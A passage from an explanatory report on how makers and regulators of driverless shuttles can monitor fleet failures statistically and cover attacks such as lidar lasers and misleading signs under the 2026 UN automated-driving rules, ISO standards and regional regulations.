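The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with €1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20, because a higher chance would make the average result more than €1. With α = 0.05, the chance of ever halting an acceptable fleet is likewise at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues. Repeating an ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate every week would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks were independent.

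Suppose the shuttle's maker tolerates one failure in 1,000 trips and wants to detect a rise to one in 100. Then p₀ = 0.001 and r = 0.01, so a failure multiplies the score by 10 and a clean trip multiplies it by about 0.991. With α = 0.05, the monitor halts the fleet when the score reaches 20. Two failures in about the first 178 trips are enough to trigger a halt, because they multiply the score by 100 and the clean trips have not yet reduced it below 20. If the failure rate is 0.01 from the start, the monitor halts the fleet after roughly 200 to 400 trips on average.

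The same score reacts slowly if failures start later. After 1,000 clean trips, it has fallen to about 0.00012. Five failures in a row would raise it only to about 12, so it takes six to halt the fleet. An attacker who waits through a long quiet period can therefore cause several extra failures before the monitor responds.

Change-detection methods solve this by restarting the score at 1 whenever it falls below 1. Two failures close together then halt the fleet even after years of clean trips. But the maker loses the 5% limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm. With these settings, a fleet that fails at exactly the tolerated rate would halt needlessly about once every 7,000 trips, or about every ten weeks at 100 trips a day. The maker can raise the threshold to make false alarms rarer, but the monitor will then take longer to detect a real change.

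Failures that happen together complicate the calculation. The limit on false alarms assumes that each trip has at most a p₀ chance of failing, whatever happened on earlier trips. If seven cars enter the same closure, the later ones had a much higher chance of failing. Counting seven failures would halt the fleet at once, which may well be right if the cars are still heading for the closure. To estimate how often new faults appear, the maker should count one event instead.

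### What monitoring cannot do

The monitor reacts only after something has gone wrong. If the maker counted only deaths as failures, two people might die before the fleet halted. The maker should therefore also count less serious events that tend to precede injuries, such as near misses and entries into closed lanes. Even this may not help against an attack on many vehicles at once. If somebody triggers the same fault in 500 shuttles within a minute, the score may pass its threshold at the second report, when the other 498 are already failing.

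Monitoring also can't count events that nobody detects. If a laser hides a pedestrian from the shuttle's lidar and the shuttle narrowly misses them, its records may show no failure. Suppose the true failure rate rises to 0.01 but the maker detects only one failure in ten. The recorded rate is then 0.001, which the maker tolerates, and without restarts the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever halting the fleet. The maker can look for missing events by comparing the vehicles' records with police reports, passengers' complaints and recordings from roadside cameras.

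Halting a fleet can itself cause harm, as the stalled cars in San Francisco showed. An attacker who can stage two failures close together could also take every shuttle out of service. The maker can reduce both risks by letting shuttles finish their trips and by halting only the affected part of the service. Waymo did something similar in November when it stopped using freeways but kept driving on city streets. A partial halt works only if the maker can tell which conditions are causing the failures, and an attacker may be able to repeat the attack somewhere else.

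## What do regulators and standards require?

In much of the world, a shuttle maker needs a public authority's approval before it can sell its vehicles. The evidence that authorities accept affects which threats the maker spends money to address. In June 2026, a United Nations forum called WP.29 adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles.

### Two UN rules with the same core

WP.29 adopted two rules because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a treaty that also includes China and the United States. According to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, whereas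 a global technical regulation is a template that each country can choose to turn into national law.

Twelve members, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, voted for the global regulation on 24 June, and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027. Officials are still writing guidance on both rules, which may be adopted in March 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first applicants may have to work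 from a draft.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. For the shuttle, one claim in the safety case might be that it stops for pedestrians at the hospital crossing. The argument might be that it detects them at least 20 metres away and needs 9.5 metres to stop. The evidence would be the simulated runs, track tests and road records that support the 20-metre figure. An authority or its assessor then reviews the case.

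The maker has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, calls this comparison insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. The choice of criteria can affect whether a system that is vulnerable to attack passes. If a laser hid a pedestrian from the shuttle's lidar, a careful human driver would still see the pedestrian, so the shuttle would fail a case-by-case comparison, though it could pass one based on the average over all trips.

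After approval, makers must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, report significant events soon afterwards and periodically describe broader trends. Vehicles must also carry a data recorder. An amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs requires images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 25 kilometres an hour the shuttle covers about 49 metres in seven seconds, so the images would probably show a misleading board even if somebody removed it later. But if the board only made the shuttle turn back, that might not trigger the recording.

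Monitoring also depends on the manufacturer staying in business. In May 2026, Germany asked what should happen when a manufacturer closes and can't fulfil these duties (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). After a closure, attackers could keep studying software that nobody was monitoring or repairing.

### What the rules ask of simulated tests

The rules combine virtual, track and real-road tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by a company that sells testing software, quotes several paragraphs of Regulation No. 185. Assessors check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" is sufficient to support the safety case. The manufacturer chooses its own coverage metrics and targets and must justify them. Its scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor.

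The safety case counts as robust only if the evidence "provides reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events". Whether the maker must consider an attack therefore depends largely on whether it counts as foreseeable. Trapping a robotaxi with traffic cones is plainly foreseeable after the incidents in Denver, and a laser attack that researchers have published arguably is too. Excluding attacks that nobody has thought of is a reasonable limit for a legal duty, but it means that a maker can meet the requirement in full and remain vulnerable to an adversary who invents one.

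An amendment that WP.29 adopted with the global regulation requires the maker to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, authorities would judge whether the test environments are suitable and could require demonstrations, audits or more tests. For the shuttle, an honest list of limitations would include lasers aimed at the lidar, and an assessor could use that entry to decide what to test on the physical sensor.

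Lambertenghi and colleagues describe earlier UN guidelines that recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the compared scenarios. They write that qualifying a simulator this way does not establish that the vehicle's perception is robust.

### Can an assessor ask for more than the simulator can do?

Two proposals from April 2026 deal with tests that the maker did not choose. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed letting assessors identify situations missing from the maker's evidence and request tests of them. Assessors could also vary the existing tests, for example by changing the starting conditions or going beyond the operational design domain. But SAE expected such variations to be "reasonable and compatible with the limitations and abilities of the toolchains", according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs.

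The European Commission's proposal concerns confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, virtual tests under this proposal, as under the other, should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. GlobalAutoRegs lists no decision on either proposal, so the final rules or guidance may not include this wording.

The condition makes technical sense because passing a simulated laser test means nothing if the simulator cannot model the laser. But assessors might treat the condition as a limit on the whole assessment, and then the approval would not cover what the simulator omits. They can avoid this by requiring a track test instead, with a real laser aimed at a real lidar. The maker's list of limitations would then also serve as a list of candidates for physical tests.

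### A standard for the simulators themselves

Until November 2026, there was no internationally agreed way to judge whether a simulator was trustworthy enough for this purpose. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which provides a qualification scheme for virtual test environments. Manufacturers can use the scheme to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

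The scheme has three levels: how the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how engineers use it. For the shuttle, performance might include how closely the simulated braking distance matches the real one. Development might include how the toolchain's programmers check and record changes. Use might include whether the engineers ran the simulator only at speeds at which they had compared it with the real shuttle.

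None of these levels is specifically about adversaries. A toolchain could perform well, come from a careful development process and be used properly to simulate pedestrian crossings in rain, yet have no model of a laser. An assessor worried about attacks can best raise them under the level that covers usage. If the maker cites simulated runs as evidence that the shuttle resists lidar spoofing, the assessor can ask whether anyone has compared the simulated lidar with a real one under attack.

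The standard may also need to change as simulators change. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he looks forward to it covering the latest simulation methods. Those may include learned simulators, whose errors are harder to trace to a particular equation or setting.

### The separate rules for security

Vehicle security has its own approval rules. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the UN commission to which WP.29 belongs, covers the cyber security of vehicles and the management system that a maker needs for it. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and it applies to passenger vehicles such as the shuttle. Its requirements map closely to the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle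 Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises ISO/SAE 21434 as covering threat analysis, security goals and verification throughout a vehicle's life. In threat analysis, engineers start with an adversary and ask what they might want to damage, how they could reach it and how difficult that would be. Engineers don't need to know how often the attack has happened, so this avoids the main weakness of an estimate based on P.

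The new driving rules require automated systems to incorporate cyber security, Inside Global Tech reports. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes this as a duty throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulation No. 155. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one proposal for the guidance would have makers report "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (an electronic control unit, one of the vehicle's built-in computers). It would also delete a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. These descriptions focus on the vehicle's electronics, and none mentions strangers who interfere with a vehicle without touching its computers or network.

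Safety guidance is also separate from cyber security guidance. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* gives the scope of a document on achieving and demonstrating the safety of automated driving. The document covers design, testing and operation after release, but only outlines cyber security considerations. Specialists have good reasons to work from separate standards, but a hazard that involves both safety and security may be missing from both sets of documents.

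### Who has to consider a misleading sign?

Suppose someone puts up a handwritten sign about the hospital stop, and the shuttle turns back with a patient inside. No part has failed, and nobody has broken into the software.

ISO 26262, the main standard for hazards caused by faults, does not cover this case because there is no fault. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but create a hazard because their specification or performance is inadequate. Its aim, as quoted in slides by NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, is the absence of unreasonable risk from "hazardous behaviours related to functional insufficiencies". Obeying an unofficial board fits that description. If a contractor had put the board up by mistake, the maker would clearly have to consider it under ISO 21448.

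It is less clear whether ISO 21448 covers deliberate interference. The standard includes foreseeable misuse but excludes cyber security threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. This exclusion may apply to a passenger who jams the shuttle's doors open, but it is debatable whether it applies to a stranger holding a board on the pavement, who isn't using the shuttle.

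Regulation No. 155 is not a perfect fit either. Its annex of threats includes hacking and also manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. A laser that creates false lidar points resembles the magnet because it falsifies a measurement. The camera records the board accurately, and the error comes from how the software interprets the words, so the board is a different kind of case. The table gives one reasonable reading of who has to consider each case.

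| Rule or standard | Board put up by mistake | Board put up by an attacker | Laser aimed at the lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Yes | Debatable | Debatable |
| Regulation No. 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Debatable | Probably |
| Safety case under Regulation No. 185 | If foreseeable | If foreseeable | If foreseeable |

The safety team could therefore dismiss the board as an attack, while the security team dismisses it as a perception problem. The safety case is the best place to catch this gap, because the maker has to argue that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and a passenger bears the same risk whatever the motive behind the board. One practical solution is to make a named engineer responsible for every hazard that someone could deliberately cause without hacking. An assessor could then ask that engineer what the shuttle does when it sees the board.

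The two teams would still do different work. Safety engineers can make the shuttle ignore unofficial instructions, which helps whether a board misleads it accidentally or deliberately. Security engineers can then look for wording, colours or a forged official sign that would still make it obey.

### Europe, China and the United States

The EU had rules before the UN did. Regulation 2022/1426 requires makers to have a safety management system, sets criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains, and specifies which data makers must report from vehicles in use, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex. The European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add UN Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon after adoption.

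China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027. While it was awaiting approval, the industry ministry said it covered all the core technical content of the global regulation and added more detailed requirements, according to TMTPost's *中国牵头制定的联合国自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布*. The standard also adds uniform test scenarios to the combination of virtual, track and road tests. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) mentions stronger requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse and abuse.

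Uniform scenarios make it easier to compare vehicles and harder for a maker to choose only convenient tests. They also help a test-aware adversary predict the tests. An authority can keep most of the benefits of uniformity by publishing the types of scenario and choosing the exact speeds, positions and objects on the day of the test.

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mainly intervenes after deployment, through investigations and recalls. As of May 2026, there was no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the treaty are expected to start adopting some or all of a new global regulation into national law, but can decline if they give written reasons. NHTSA (2026) has also proposed streamlining its crash-reporting requirement and extending it for another three years.

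| Place | Main rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries applying UN approvals | Regulation No. 185 | Awaiting the end of the objection period |
| EU | Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March |
| China | GB 44721-2026 | Takes effect in July 2027 |
| United States | Maker certifies its own vehicles | Global regulation not yet in national law |

Consumer Reports warns that if the United States adopts safety cases without independent review, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Independent review matters especially for attacks, because an outside assessor might identify an attack that the maker did not think of and therefore left out of its own list of hazards.

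SAFE, an American energy-security group, warned NHTSA that standardised data access and reporting after deployment could help outsiders reverse engineer the systems. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring makers to report to them in full, but not publishing details of a weakness until the maker has repaired it.

### Do combined tests and monitoring solve the problem?

François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party responsible for the new rules, told Xinhua that they create a common framework for legally enabling fully autonomous vehicles (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). Supporters can argue that the rules already allow for imperfect simulators. Track tests may expose conditions missing from the simulator, road tests may expose conditions missing from the track, and monitoring can reveal what all three missed. Regular audits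 should also make it harder for a maker to ignore what it learns.

This answer is strong for ordinary hazards but weaker for attacks. If the simulator models wet cobblestones incorrectly, the shuttle will still drive on real ones on the first rainy day of road tests. But attackers may not target the vehicle during the track and road tests, and monitoring reacts only after something has gone wrong.

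*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026), which analyses the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, is more critical. It starts from the problem that nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an automated vehicle will behave in an open environment. Eriksson finds that regulators have responded by restricting where the vehicle may operate, testing its overall behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how each component works, and extending testing to public roads and to the period after sale.

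As a result, Eriksson argues, testing and deployment are no longer separate, and members of the public become subjects in "a continuously extended laboratory". Approval never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators and makers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the vehicles are on the road.

One reply is that no vehicle approval removes all uncertainty, and that waiting for certainty means more people are hurt if driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers. Restricting the operational design domain also limits how many people are exposed to danger, since a slow shuttle on one short route endangers far fewer than a fleet on every road in the country. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, takes a middle position, welcoming the rules but calling them the beginning of an evolving framework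 rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

Eriksson's criticism is harder to answer when there is an adversary, because attackers can also learn from tests on public roads. Anyone on the pavement can experiment on the shuttle without having to report the result. An authority can reduce that advantage by having a hired team try to defeat the physical shuttle on a closed track before approval, and again after major software updates. The team will not find every attack, but it can look for them without passengers on board.
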